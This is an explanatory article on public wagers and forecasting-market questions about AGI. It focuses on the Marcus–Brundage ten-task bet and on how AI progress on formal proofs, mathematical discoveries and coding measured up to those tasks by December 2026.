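# Public bets and forecasting-platform questions on artificial general intelligence by 2027–2030

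## How a bet or a forecasting question on AGI works

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Researchers have no agreed test for it and disagree widely about when it will arrive. Since 2002, some people have staked money on dated, written claims about it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made the first well-known wager of this kind, on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, judges hold typed conversations with people and machines and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil (2002) explained the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*. The best-known bet today is between Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI when they made it in December 2024. It is based on ten tasks for AI to complete by the end of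 2027. The websites Metaculus, Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket also run open questions on AGI.

The short-timeline side bets that AGI, or some stand-in for it, will arrive by a set date, and the sceptic bets that it will not. The sceptic may still expect it a few years later.

### The five parts

Every bet or forecasting question on AGI has a claim, a deadline, a stake or score, an adjudicator and a settlement. In an invented example, Ada thinks AI will soon take over office jobs, and Ben doubts it. Their written claim is that an AI system will do the whole job of a remote bookkeeper at a real firm for six months, with no more errors than the last person who held the job. The deadline is 31 December 2029. Ada stakes $100 and Ben stakes $300. Their adjudicator is a retired accountant whom both trust. To settle the bet, the loser pays the winner within thirty days of the accountant's ruling.

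The written conditions ("the whole job", "six months", "no more errors") are the resolution criteria, and the accountant's ruling is the resolution. The accountant can rule yes or no, or annul the bet, for instance if no firm will open its books. The bet needs a deadline because without one Ada could always answer "not yet" and Ben could never win.

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, with Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, bet the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that explosive economic growth is near. Their contract, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), does not use the term AGI. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. His side staked $60,000 and Moll's side $240,000. Official figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis decide the outcome, or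 a neutral arbiter does if the result is ambiguous or the bureau drops the series. The losers pay the winners directly, with an adjustment for inflation. Nobody holds the stakes until then, and the terms describe the bet as "an honor commitment backed by reputation".

MacAskill's side of that contract wins as soon as one qualifying quarter appears in the data, which could be in 2030, while Moll's side can win only when the bureau publishes its figure for the end of 2033. Most bets on AGI can likewise resolve yes on any day up to the deadline but can resolve no only at the deadline.

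### Three forms

The oldest form is a bet between named people, which needs very little formal setup. In *Long Term Bets*, jefftk describes agreeing on most such bets and confirming them over email, and suggests a shared investment account when the sum is larger or the parties trust each other less. People with very little trust in each other can use Long Bets, a service of the Long Now Foundation, which also administers the Kurzweil–Kapor wager. According to *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (jefftk, 2019), the two sides must stake equal amounts of at least $200 each, and a charity chosen by the winner receives both stakes and half of the investment income. The adjudicator in a private bet can be anyone the parties accept, even one of themselves. For example, the economist Bryan Caplan has a bet on world output with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Under the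 terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan himself will try to count production that official statistics miss.

Users of a forecasting site don't need an opponent. On Metaculus, a user enters a probability, or spreads probability over a range of dates if the question asks when something will happen. After the question resolves, the site scores each forecast using a rule that, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, gives users the best score on average when they report their sincere beliefs. Metaculus also combines the forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. For a date question, the site shows the median date with a range around it. Only Metaculus' administrators can resolve questions, so question writers have no say in the outcome.

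People arguing about AGI often cite two Metaculus questions from 2020. Anthony (2020), a user of the site, posted the first in January, on "weakly general" AI. The second, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in August and has a harder list of tests.

A Metaculus forecaster has only a score to lose. Scott Alexander, who uses the site, doubted that people care much about their scores. In *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that he had never heard anybody casually mention their Metaculus score in conversation, though he conceded that the system somehow works anyway.

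The third form is a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares in an outcome. A share pays $1 if the outcome happens and nothing if it doesn't. If Ada and Ben's claim were on a market, Ada would buy Yes shares and Ben would buy No shares, each from whichever stranger offered the best price. Heavy buying of Yes pushes its price up. Neither of them would have to wait for 2029, because a trader can sell at any time. A trader who bought a Yes share at 25 cents and sold it at 40 would make 15 cents, however the claim was later resolved.

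The Information, a technology news outlet, calls Kalshi and Polymarket the two biggest prediction markets. Both use real money, and both have let people trade on whether OpenAI will announce AGI within a given year. Kalshi's contract, listed on the trading service Solflare as *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, resolves to yes if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI. A broader Kalshi contract, listed there as *When will any company achieve AGI?*, covers any company, but a company's description of its system as "near-AGI" or "AGI-level" does not count. Polymarket warns its users that a market's rules, not its title, determine the outcome.

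Manifold works in the same way with play money. It gives new users its currency, mana, for free and does not let anyone exchange it for cash. Any user can open a market, and its creator decides how it resolves, though moderators overturn these decisions in exceptional cases. In Manifold's *AGI When?* market, traders buy shares in particular years instead of in "yes" or "no".

The forms also overlap. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question and its criteria into a play-money market. Metaculus's *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* is a forecasting question about a private bet.

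### From stakes and prices to probabilities

Ada risks $100 to win $300. If she puts the chance of a yes at p, she expects to gain 300 × p and to lose 100 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is 100/400, or 25%. That figure is her break-even probability, the probability at which the bet is worth nothing to her. In general:

break-even probability = own stake / (own stake + other side's stake)

For Ben the calculation is 300/400, so he expects to break even if he thinks a no is 75% likely. The two break-even figures always add up to 100%. Ada should take the bet if she thinks the chance of a yes is above 25%, and Ben should take it if he thinks it is below 25%. An onlooker can tell from the odds which side of 25% each of them is on, but not how far from it.

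Published bets often include the implied probability. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) staked $5,000 against $25,000 and gave the implied probability of a crash as 16.67%, which is 5/(5 + 25). The growth bet's odds of 4:1 imply a probability of 20%, which is 60/(60 + 240). Beginners tend to read 4:1 as one chance in four because they leave the smaller stake out of the total. On Long Bets the stakes are equal, so the break-even probability is always 50%, and a sceptic who puts the chance of AGI by some date at 40% would sign the same contract as one who puts it at 1%.

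A share price is already the result of the same formula. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* gives the example of a Yes contract at 70 cents and a No contract at 30. The two buyers together put in a dollar, and the winner takes it. The Yes buyer therefore risks 70 cents to win 30 and breaks even at 70%. Polymarket likewise treats a price of $0.65 as a chance of about 65%, and on Manifold a 75% market means a trader will pay up to 75 mana for a return of 100.

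A market price is the price at which the latest buyer and seller traded. It can differ from the probability either of them assigns to the event, because traders forgo interest on their money while they wait to be paid. Reading the price as what "the market believes" therefore requires an inference. Metaculus forecasts don't require it, since users enter their probabilities directly.

### Why people bet on AI in public

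Few people make these bets for the money. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage each promised to donate their stake whoever wins, and said they wanted to add "concrete predictions" to the public discussion. Vague claims such as "AI will change everything soon" and "AI is mostly hype" are easy to make and hard to disprove, however little or much AI progresses.

The essayist Freddie deBoer, a sceptic, offered to bet Scott Alexander that the US economy will still be basically normal in February 2029. DeBoer chose economic figures because "fuzzy terms" like AGI "let people move the goalposts endlessly" (quoted in Kling, *AI and the Economy*). One reader who commented on the offer at deBoer's site argued that a bet pushes people to write down exactly what they predict, shows who was right before anyone can claim to have meant something else, and leaves a little evidence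 about whom to trust next time. That reader did not care whether any money changed hands. Other commenters saw the stake as a test of confidence, because even a token sum makes a silly claim cost something.

One critical reader said the habit of challenging people to bet came from professional traders, who find a sudden refusal suspicious, and thought it unfair to press ordinary people to bet. Another doubted that winners would ever collect. A further complaint was that betting "devolves into endless lawyering over definitions".

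The comments on deBoer's offer support that complaint. One of his conditions was that no single occupational category in the official labour statistics would lose half its jobs. A reader pointed out that some of those categories are tiny, so deBoer could lose over a collapse that hardly anyone would notice, and proposed a minimum size of a million jobs. This was lawyering, but it exposed a gap between what deBoer meant and what he had written while the terms were still only an offer. The growth bet was revised in the same way. Moll proposed it on 14 August 2026, and by the next day the parties had added one clause to exclude a rebound from a recession and another to count only human beings in the population. Much of a bet's value comes from arguing over the terms like this before signing.

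The objection is stronger against terms that nobody can define precisely in advance. Marcus and Brundage's list includes books of "Pulitzer-caliber", which no official statistic measures. They left that judgment to a panel with "broad discretion", so the argument over definitions will take place before judges at the end of the bet. Kalshi's contracts avoid this argument because they depend only on whether a company has made an announcement. As a result, a company's marketing department could settle the question without any change in what AI can do. Nobody has yet written a test for AGI that is both hard to dispute and clearly about AGI, and each of these instruments trades some clarity for relevance or some relevance for clarity.

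### The main instruments

The stand-ins for AGI vary widely. The bet in *AI Bet!*, by the economist Caplan, requires an AI to take his six most recent midterm exams by January 2029. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* follows a bet by the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu on a list of milestones, from mathematics benchmarks to a robot that can do the dishes. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* treats deBoer's offer as if Alexander had accepted it.

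| Parties or site | Deadline | What is tested | Who decides | At stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil against Kapor | 2029 | Turing test | Human judges, in a wager run by the Long Now Foundation | Money for charity |
| Marcus and Brundage | End of 2027 | Whether AI can do at least 8 of 10 tasks | Panel that both parties agree on | $2,000 from Marcus or $20,000 from Brundage, to charity |
| Anthony's "weakly general" AI question on Metaculus | Open until 2200 | List of tests | Metaculus administrators | Score |
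| Metaculus, first general AI system | Open until December 2199 | Harder list, including a two-hour Turing test with judges who try their best to unmask the AI | Metaculus administrators | Score |
| Manifold, "AGI When?" | Resolves to a year; the last option covers 2049 and after | High-quality Turing test | The market's creator | Play money |
| Kalshi on OpenAI, as listed by Solflare | Before 2027, 2028 or 2030 | OpenAI's announcement of AGI | Kalshi, from OpenAI's own statement | Real money |
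| Kalshi on any company, as listed by Solflare | Before 2029, 2030 or 2031 | Explicit official announcement of AGI | Kalshi | Real money |
| Polymarket on OpenAI | End of a given year | OpenAI's announcement of AGI | Proposer who posts a bond; a vote of token holders after repeated disputes | Real money |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | End of 2033 | US real GDP per person at least 15% above its earlier peak | Official statistics; neutral arbiter if unclear | $60,000 against $240,000 |
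| Manifold on Barnett and Besiroglu's bet | End of 2025 | Whether at most one listed milestone has fallen | Manifold | Play money |
| Manifold on deBoer's offer | 14 February 2029 | Whether US economic indicators stay within wide limits | The market's creator | Play money |

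## The Brundage–Marcus bet and its terms

Gary Marcus is a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He has made predictions about the limits of neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, since 2001. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for six years, most recently as senior adviser for AGI readiness, and left in October 2024. Marcus and Brundage published the terms of their bet on 30 December 2024. If AI systems can perform at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

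Brundage, who is betting on fast progress, expects AI to advance very rapidly by default but thinks there should be "brakes". Marcus also worries about rapid progress if work on aligning AI with human values doesn't keep up.

### Where the tasks came from

All ten tasks come from two essays in which Marcus answered predictions by Elon Musk. In May 2022, Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus replied with *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, which lists five things he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029. He ordered them from the easiest for most people to those that need the most expertise: follow a film, understand a novel, work as a cook in any kitchen, write a long program without bugs, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would have won if AI managed three of the five. Marcus took AGI to mean flexible,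 general intelligence "with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence".

The second essay, *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, addressed a much bolder prediction, Musk's April 2024 guess that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus pointed out that a single intellectual task that the best humans can do and AI can't would refute this. He listed fourteen tasks that he thought were out of AI's reach. Eleven were things that ordinary people do, such as mastering a new video game or babysitting in an unfamiliar home. The other three, which some of the most skilled people occasionally manage, were writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery.

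Marcus and Brundage combined the two lists and dropped every task that involves physical action, because they did not want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware or on robotics, to which Brundage had paid less attention. This removed the cooking task from the 2022 list and seven tasks from the 2024 list, including driving, cleaning houses and looking after children. Marcus had described all seven as things ordinary people do, and all three prize-level tasks remained, so the list became harder on average, at least by human standards.

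Brundage and Marcus describe their list as four tasks for ordinary adults, two for human experts and four at the limits of the most proficient humans. They do not say which tasks belong to which group, but the numbers fit the order of the list.

| Task | Level | Marcus's earlier list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about it | Ordinary adult | 2022 and 2024 |
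| 2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | 2022 |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications | Ordinary adult | 2024 |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | 2024 |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | 2024 |
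| 6. Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert, without just gluing existing code together | Expert | 2022 |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | Limit of human ability | 2024 |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human involvement | Limit of human ability | 2024 |
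| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement | Limit of human ability | 2024 |
| 10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Limit of human ability | 2022 |

The levels are rough. In 2024 Marcus had counted legal briefs among the things that ordinary people do.

### What counts as success

Brundage can't win with ten completely separate systems. The terms allow some tailoring to each task, because people also need preparation. Nobody expects someone who has never seen a film to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. But the cost of tailoring must be reasonable, and a system built from scratch for one task doesn't count.

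The terms do not specify a maximum number of systems, and the judges can decide how general the successful ones are. Marcus has used a stricter rule elsewhere. In June 2024 he added a note to his 2022 proposal that one system must do all three required tasks, and in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* he predicted that no "single system" would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. If by 2027 one model can write the novels and another can write the code, the judges could count both under the terms of the bet, but the stricter rule would not let the two models' results be combined.

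A task can also count as done if nobody has done it, as long as it is technically feasible by the end of 2027 at a modest cost, which Marcus and Brundage put at roughly $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of work per task. They did not want AI to fail a task merely because no company had tried it, for example because it had no commercial value. Spending $50 million to get one good screenplay out of a model would far exceed the limit.

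This clause favours Brundage, but it is hard to apply when nobody has tried a task, because the judges then have to estimate what a million dollars of computing power would have achieved. They could ask someone to try it, but ten attempts at the full limit would cost $10 million, more than 400 times the two stakes combined, and the terms don't specify who would pay.

Brundage and Marcus will choose the judges together. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide, so the ruling may not come until well into 2028. They also have discretion over cases with no right answer. One reader asked what an AI should say about a film that still divides people who have watched it several times. Marcus said that he would not be a judge himself, but that he would accept "hard to say" followed by considerations in each direction.

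### The amendments

After agreeing on the text of the bet, Marcus and Brundage added a note about the 10:1 odds. They say the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and advise readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

They also specified that the biographies and obituaries must match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. This makes the third task easier to judge, since the judges can compare an AI's obituary with a published one. It also makes the task harder, because professional journalists write the newspaper's obituaries and few ordinary adults could match their work, although the task is still in the group meant for ordinary adults.

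The mathematics task changed the most. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had originally framed it as requiring an AI to convert "arbitrary proofs" into symbolic form. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about its structure. A published proof usually relies on theorems from other papers, which rely on others, and a computer can check the proof only if all of them are in symbolic form too. An AI could therefore fail on a short proof because it would also need decades of earlier work in symbolic form.

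After Litt and Davis discussed the problem, Marcus and Brundage narrowed the task to proofs whose theorems and definitions are already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that someone can trace back to those libraries by reading a limited number of extra pages. They have not yet set that number. The AI will get 20 such papers from different areas of mathematics and must succeed on all 20.

The narrower choice of papers makes the task easier, but getting all 20 right is still hard. If an AI has a 95% chance of success on each paper, and its failures are unrelated, it will get all 20 right only about 36% of the time. It needs a success rate of almost 97% per paper to have a 50% chance of getting them all right.

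Mantic's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, a copy of a Manifold market, shows how differently people can read the original wording. The market's creator will accept an AI that can convert at least 75% of the proofs in mathematics papers posted to arXiv that year. An AI with a 75% success rate on the bet's 20 papers would pass about once in 300 attempts. The comparison is inexact because the market includes proofs that the bet now excludes.

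Both versions leave unclear whether an AI should pass if it produces a valid proof that fits the author's description but is not the one the author had in mind. A reader of Marcus's 2022 essay raised this question, pointing out that a proof written in ordinary language may not contain enough detail to determine a single formal version. In the bet, the judges would have to decide.

### Is eight out of ten a fair test of AGI?

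Many readers thought the list was too hard. One commenter on Marcus and Brundage's post wrote that the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks were "verging on 'super' intelligence" and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. Another offered to take Marcus's side even if AI had to complete only six or seven tasks to win.

The history of the list supports these readers. Marcus wrote the three prize-level tasks to refute a claim that AI would be smarter than any human, and his 2022 list, which was about AGI, had nothing like them. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so even if it does the other seven, it must still do at least one of these three for him to win.

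In January 2025, Metaculus users put a 96% chance on AI achieving more than two of Marcus's five original tasks before 2030, enough to meet his 2022 threshold, but gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning the new bet. The gap suggests how much difference the new list made, although some of it must come from the earlier deadline and the higher threshold. But the same users put the novel task at 99% and the proof task at 90% before 2030, so they expected AI to be able to do much of the list soon.

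Other tests of AGI set a lower standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes giving AI the kinds of tests psychologists use to measure separate mental abilities in people. Its standard is a well-educated adult, and most well-educated adults will never write a Pulitzer-calibre book. But it is stricter in another way, because only a score of 100% counts as AGI, while the bet allows AI to fail two tasks completely.

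In September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Even the tasks meant for ordinary adults may be too hard for many adults. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion, gleem responded that Marcus had set the bar "quite high", asked how much education the adults were supposed to have, and thought most people would find the first four tasks harder than Marcus expects.

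Some readers thought the prize-level tasks were easier than they sound. "Calibre" doesn't require an actual prize, and one reader suggested a blind test in which judges read unfamiliar books or screenplays by people and AI. The AI would pass if the judges grouped one of its works with the human prize-winners. That reader also thought a specialised system like AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins and won its developers a Nobel Prize, might meet the requirements of the science task. I doubt the terms would allow this, because they require little or no human involvement and rule out systems made for a single task, and a human team built AlphaFold for one kind of problem.

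Some of the tasks may instead be too easy, or at least too loosely defined. One reader noticed that the terms rarely specify how often an AI must succeed, so a single brief without invented cases might count even if it were a fluke. Only the novel and programming tasks include the word "reliably", and only the mathematics task has a required score. Another reader objected to measuring programs by length. An operating system kernel is far harder to write than a blogging site of the same size, and 10,000 lines can do much more in some programming languages than in others.

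Another complaint was that the list leaves out ordinary work. A reader who worked in IT support proposed that an AI should do everything IT staff do for a month without human help, including answering confused users and recovering from updates that go wrong. This would be closer to what employers might want from AGI than writing a screenplay, and it wouldn't require exceptional talent.

Marcus and Brundage claim less for the list than many of these objections assume. They agree that success on eight of the ten tasks would be "strong evidence" that AI had become general, but they do not say that an AI that does fewer isn't AGI. The difficulty of the prize-level tasks makes a win for Brundage more convincing, because an AI that can do eight such varied tasks is hard to dismiss as narrow. It also makes a win for Marcus less informative. If AI can do the first six tasks and the mathematics by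 the end of 2027, but can't write a great book or screenplay or make a great discovery, Brundage will owe $20,000 even though many people would call such a system AGI.

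## Where the ten tasks stood in December 2026

With a year to go, AI had come closest to succeeding at the mathematics task, and there was a serious but disputed claim that it had completed the discovery task. The results on the other eight depended largely on tests the judges had not yet set, so the table marks six of those tasks "open".

| Task | Standing in December 2026 | What judges could disagree about |
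|---|---|---|
| 1. Films | Open | How to score "know when to laugh", and whether one invented detail is a failure |
| 2. Novels | Open | How many wrong answers "reliably" allows |
| 3. Biographies and obituaries | Open | Whether a small factual error is an "obvious" fabrication |
| 4. Video games | Open | How much helper software the AI may use, and whose hours count |
| 5. Legal briefs | Open | Who decides that a brief is persuasive |
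| 6. Bug-free programs | Open; AI has written very large bodies of machine-checked proof code | Whether proofs count as programs, and what counts as a bug |
| 7. Books | Not shown | What "Pulitzer-calibre" means without a prize |
| 8. Screenplays | Not shown | How to judge a script that nobody has filmed |
| 9. Discoveries | Arguable | Whether mathematics is science, and how much human help is "little" |
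| 10. Proofs | Close | Whether people may correct the AI's output |

### Turning proofs into checkable code

Most of the recent work on this task uses Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program at Lean's core checks every step. Proofs can build on mathlib, a shared library of results already written in Lean.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents worked largely on their own for about eleven days and wrote roughly 13 million lines of code, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

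Seven weeks later the company Axiom Math released an even larger formalization, of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of every finite system of symmetries. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean.

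After these two projects it is hard to argue that a proof could be too long or too advanced for AI to convert. But the bet requires an AI to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get every one right, whereas Anthropic and Axiom each chose one famous theorem and worked on it until they succeeded. Axiom also had a lot of human help. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 people. The bet's guide of ten person-weeks per task would cover about three people working full time for 24 days.

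A closer match to the bet's test came in November, when Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Lean*, had an AI system convert each of 20 research papers into a complete Lean project. The system reads the PDF, splits the paper into definitions, lemmas and theorems, and maps how they depend on each other. One agent writes each statement in Lean, another compares its meaning with the paper, and a third repairs any mismatch. Other agents then plan and write the proofs, starting with the items that depend on nothing else. If they fail repeatedly and conclude that a statement lacks an assumption, the system can add one.

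All 20 projects passed Lean's checks with no gaps in the proofs. Four experts then compared the Lean statements with the papers, two to each paper. They judged 473 of the 494 items faithful to the source, and 13 of the 20 papers had no discrepancies. In the worst paper, 6 of 24 items were wrong.

Lean could not catch these errors because it checks only that a proof establishes the statement in the code. If a paper proves something about all convex functions and the AI writes a statement about only smooth convex functions, Lean will accept a correct proof of the narrower claim. In one case Bai and colleagues describe, the system assumed key facts that it should have derived.

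Thirteen out of 20 falls well short of the bet's test, but AI may be closer to passing than this score suggests. Bai and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model from the generation before GPT-6. They also used little of the bet's budget. The 20 papers took about 2.2 billion tokens, the word fragments that AI companies charge for. Even at $50 per million, the list price for text written by the newer GPT-6 Astra, those tokens would cost about $110,000, against the bet's guide of $1 million. The total excludes a final stage of tidying the proofs, but it includes text that the models only read, which usually costs less.

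The experts then repaired every discrepancy they had found, and all 20 corrected projects passed Lean's checks. A lenient judge might count that as 20 out of 20, because the bet allows ten person-weeks of effort and the mathematics task, unlike the three prize-level tasks, has no condition about human involvement. A strict judge would object that the AI has to do the converting, and experts who rewrite its statements are doing part of the task. The strict reading seems closer to what Marcus and Brundage meant, since the allowance exists to keep costs modest.

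The papers were also much more alike than the bet allows. All 20 came from mathematical optimisation, and Bai and colleagues had first built a library of background results for that field, partly from a textbook. Other groups have tried other fields on a smaller scale. Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues completed one paper in number theory and one in measure theory in *LeanFlow* (2026), and could do both with Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download. *Beyond the Library* (2026) covers the main theorems of seven papers, five of them from a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Only two of the seven proofs were complete down to Lean's foundations, while the others assumed results from earlier papers.

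That shortcut might not matter much for the bet, because the amended task limits how much of a paper's background can be missing from the libraries. *AIProver* (2026) attributes the difficulty of research mathematics to long chains of definitions and lemmas that are often missing from the libraries, so if Marcus and Brundage set a low limit, it will exclude the papers that are hardest for AI.

Any of the 20 papers may also contain a mistake. Cureton and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems in the classification and had to prove it differently. No AI can faithfully convert an invalid proof into a valid one, so the judges would have to decide whether an AI could pass by finding the error or proving the theorem another way, or could not pass at all.

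AI had not passed this test by December 2026, but it will probably be able to by the end of 2027. The remaining weakness is accuracy in stating what a paper claims, but agents that compare statements with the source already catch many of these errors.

### A discovery of Nobel calibre

Two results from autumn 2026 could count towards this task. OpenAI announced the first, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with its speed becoming infinite at some point. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal AI system with the proof that a blow-up can happen.

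There is a good case that this result was achieved with "little or no human involvement". OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, and they solved this one in about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had already spent almost a year on related problems with the help of AI. OpenAI started its effort after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Buckmaster its model did not look up his data, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

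Cost is also a problem for Brundage. Willison estimated that the whole effort, about 300 billion tokens, would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes proof used about 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million at the same rate, more than six times the bet's cost guideline. OpenAI's actual costs may have been quite different, and prices could fall a lot by the end of 2027.

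The proof is harder to call "paradigm-shifting". The official problem allows an external force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof depends on a carefully contrived one. Most specialists wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without such a force. Two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already developed a method for constructing these forces. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, three others posted a proof that the method can never work without the force. "The Clay problem is settled," the mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, but the main problem, whether a fluid can blow up without an external force, remains open.

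The other candidate is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge announced on 20 November that he had proved it with Claude, and the communities that maintain Lean and mathlib have verified the proof. The hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, so the result clearly meets the bet's standard, but people dispute what Alpöge contributed.

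By his own account, Alpöge contributed a lot. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he writes that he chose to combine two very different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, then guided the project to a comparable situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". As an example, he cites Claude's proposal to repeat a certain transformation about √X times for a sum of length X. He expected that step alone to astonish other mathematicians.

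In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that current AI could not have produced it alone. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and it relied on Lean and mathlib, which have no equivalent in fields such as medicine. Marcus also objected that the proof ran to 250,000 pages and that, as far as he had heard, it introduced no new techniques.

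Marcus's point about guidance is strong. His point about techniques is weaker, because Alpöge's letter describes the ideas from the simplified setting as new, and Marcus wrote only two days after the announcement. His objection about length may stop applying, since Alpöge expects that the argument "will be massively simplified, likely immediately".

Brundage has two candidate discoveries, but the one made with little human involvement is of doubtful importance, and the very important one involved a lot of human work. A judge who requires importance and little human involvement in the same discovery would have to rule that the task has not been met for now. A more generous judge could accept the important one under the cost guide, which allows ten person-weeks, because the timeline in Alpöge's letter shows one person working for just under six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. But if any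 effort within the cost guide qualified, the phrase "little or no human involvement" would add no requirement to this task.

The judges will also have to decide whether mathematics counts as science. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the list already has a separate mathematics task. But "Nobel-calibre" describes a level of achievement, and it would be odd to reject a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because its field has no Nobel Prize. The terms also use the plural "discoveries", so one may not be enough.

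A discovery in physics, chemistry or medicine would avoid most of this argument, but it would be harder to verify. Lean can confirm a proof within days, but the importance of a scientific finding may take years to become clear, and the judges have only months. Brundage's best hope may therefore be another famous mathematical problem that an AI solves from a single prompt. After the Riemann proof, the chance on real-money markets that somebody will resolve the P versus NP problem before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in a week. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz thought the jump was an overreaction, though he had no firm view of the 2028 price.

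### Ten thousand lines without a bug

AI can clearly write programs of the required length. The Fermat project was more than a thousand times longer than the bet requires, and *EconCSLib* (2026) reports that leading models became able to write Lean well enough to check real research in early 2026. The difficulty is the requirement that AI "reliably" write "bug-free" code.

Machine-checked proofs are the closest thing to bug-free code that AI has produced at this scale. Three of the projects in *Paper2Lean* have more than 10,000 lines. The longest has 15,639, and the reviewers found nothing wrong with any of its 32 items. The system also worked from a description in ordinary language, the source paper. Brundage could present this as a success.

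Marcus could reply that the task is about software that somebody can run, such as a booking system or a game, whereas a proof only has to pass a check. The terms' reference to a "non-expert user" supports him, since few non-experts ask for proofs. A customer would also consider the 21 discrepancies bugs, because the code did not match the description even though it passed every automatic check.

Testing alone cannot prove that ordinary software has no bugs, so the judges will have to decide how hard to look. The standard is severe if they take it literally. If an AI makes an average of one mistake per 20,000 lines, scattered at random, a 10,000-line program would be free of bugs about 61% of the time. Reaching 90% would require a rate of about one mistake per 95,000 lines. Judges could reasonably ask instead whether the program has fewer bugs than professional software of the same size, but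 the terms do not include that standard.

### Films, novels and games

No program can check whether an AI has understood a film, so the judges will need to run a test, and its design could decide the result. The film has to be new, because otherwise the AI may have learned the plot from reviews. A fair test would put the same questions to human viewers and have someone mark all the answers without knowing which came from the AI. People misremember films too, so a rule against inventing even one detail could fail many of the ordinary adults Marcus and Brundage designed the task for.

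"Know when to laugh" is the oddest requirement. The judges could record an audience and check whether the AI picks out the moments when most people laughed. They could also ask the AI to explain the jokes, which would be easier to mark but tests a slightly different skill.

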